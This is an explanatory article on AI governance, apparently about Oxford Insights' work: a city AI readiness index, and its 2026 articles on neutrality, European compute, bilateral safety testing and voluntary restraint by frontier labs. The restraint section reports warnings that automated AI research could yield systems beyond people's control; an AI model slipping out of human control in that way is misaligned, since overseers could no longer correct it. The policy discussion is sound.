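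The firm's work on cities is newer. The proposed City AI Readiness Index would presumably be most useful to mayors and city officials, though its criteria are unconfirmed. The firm could not simply copy the national version, because cities seldom control privacy law or the electricity grid and it would be unfair to mark them down for either.

It is also unclear how much a city would learn from measuring its readiness. *AI readiness fails to guarantee city delivery* (Andrews, 2026) reports on the first Intelligent Cities Index from Boston Consulting Group, a much larger consultancy than Oxford Insights. In the index, some cities with strong institutions were slow to turn their plans into working services, while others with more modest foundations had made real progress. Akram Awad, a partner in the company's Dubai office, described cities that push a strong strategy but then stagnate or slow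 down when carrying it out.

Boston Consulting Group also sells advice to governments, so it has something to gain from pointing out this gap. Still, its result is a good reason to count working services separately from strategies. The timing is awkward for Oxford Insights, which announced in October that cities lacked a common framework, a month after coverage of a rival index. Its claim can still be true, since two competing frameworks are not a common one, but a second index will help cities only if it measures something the first does not.

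### The 2026 articles on AI policy

Four of the firm's articles from July to October 2026 have titles about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) or AI policy (what governments should do about those models). A title may state a conclusion but not the reasons for it, so the arguments below come from the wider debate. Stirling and his colleagues may or may not agree with them.

#### Taking sides

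"There is no side to take on frontier AI" appeared on 15 July. The title could refer to the rivalry between the United States and China, or to the dispute between people who want to speed AI up and those who want to slow it down. The first reading is perhaps more likely, because a month earlier the firm had published an article, in English and Spanish, on what a contest for power over AI governance means for "middle states".

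There is a good case for staying neutral in that rivalry. A country that cannot build frontier models may get better terms by dealing with both powers, and it avoids depending on one supplier that might later cut it off. The strongest objection is that neutrality may not be possible, because a government has to buy its chips, cloud services and models from someone, and one power may refuse to sell to a country that also buys from the other. Advising neutrality also suits a consultancy whose clients include governments with very different alliances, although that doesn't make it bad advice.

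On the speed of AI, neutrality is harder to defend. A government that does nothing has in effect accepted whatever pace the companies choose.

#### Europe and computing power

"Europe's AI Advantage is Not Compute" followed on 27 July. Compute means the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. A defender of the title's claim could point to Europe's industrial firms, health records or universities. The Dutch company ASML is a particularly good example, because only it makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. On this view, Europe would do better to build on such strengths than to spend heavily on catching up in data centres.

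Seven weeks later, a group including the Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager took a very different approach. Their strategy aims for Europe to have 15% of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one year...*.

The two positions are not quite contradictory, since Europe's advantage may lie elsewhere even if it badly needs more compute. The disagreement is about how risky it is to rent computing power from abroad. If supply stays plentiful, Europe can rent what it needs and concentrate on using it well, but good data and skilled staff will be of limited use if supply runs short or a foreign government restricts access.

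This title also fits the firm's business, because Oxford Insights sells advice on data, skills and organisation and would gain less from a programme that spent most of its money on buildings and chips.

#### Bilateral AI safety

The title of the 15 September article, "The case for bilateral AI safety", suggests cooperation between two governments rather than a treaty among many. The main attraction of this approach is speed, since two governments can agree on a text without waiting for dozens of others. They may also be willing to share sensitive information that neither would give to a large international body, such as how a model could help someone attack a computer network.

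Britain and the United States have already tried a version of this. In April 2024 they agreed that their AI safety institutes would work together to test advanced models, and later that year the institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The arrangement was useful practice, but it gave neither government the power to stop a release.

The hard part is choosing the partner. Allies find it easiest to cooperate, but an agreement between them leaves out the rival whose behaviour may worry them most. An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the leading developers, but each side would want proof that the other was keeping its promises, and would be reluctant to give foreign inspectors access to its best models. A bilateral agreement between allies is probably still worth having, although it would not solve the harder problem of getting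 rivals to agree.

#### Voluntary restraint

"Pacing the frontier: the limits of voluntary restraint" appeared on 2 October. Its title echoes two earlier documents, one of which is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had signed by its July publication or soon after. The signatories warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems.

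The signatories observed that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for setting the pace, rather than simply asking their employers to slow down. One commenter on the statement thought this would work only internationally and could make things worse if done badly.

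The other document is *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei (2026) argued that investing in safety was no longer enough, and that capabilities had to improve more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. The risks he listed included loss of control over AI systems, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and serious economic disruption. He thought commercial incentives could make them worse by causing a race to the bottom.

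That race limits what voluntary restraint can achieve. Even if every company would prefer that all of them slowed down, each would lose customers, staff and investment by slowing down alone, and its rivals might reach the same dangerous capabilities only a little later. Each therefore has a reason to carry on. A law that binds all of them removes much of that reason, though only in the countries that enforce it.

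Events since the article partly support both sides. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. The company would also delay its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Michael Parekh, citing Reuters, noted in his newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* (2026) that 14 days was far less than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wanted the law to require.

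That difference illustrates the problem, because even a company that favours restraint was willing to accept much less of it alone than it would alongside its competitors. Still, trying even a two-week waiting period can show lawmakers whether the idea is practical. Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, although one morning's price is weak evidence of what restraint would cost over several years.
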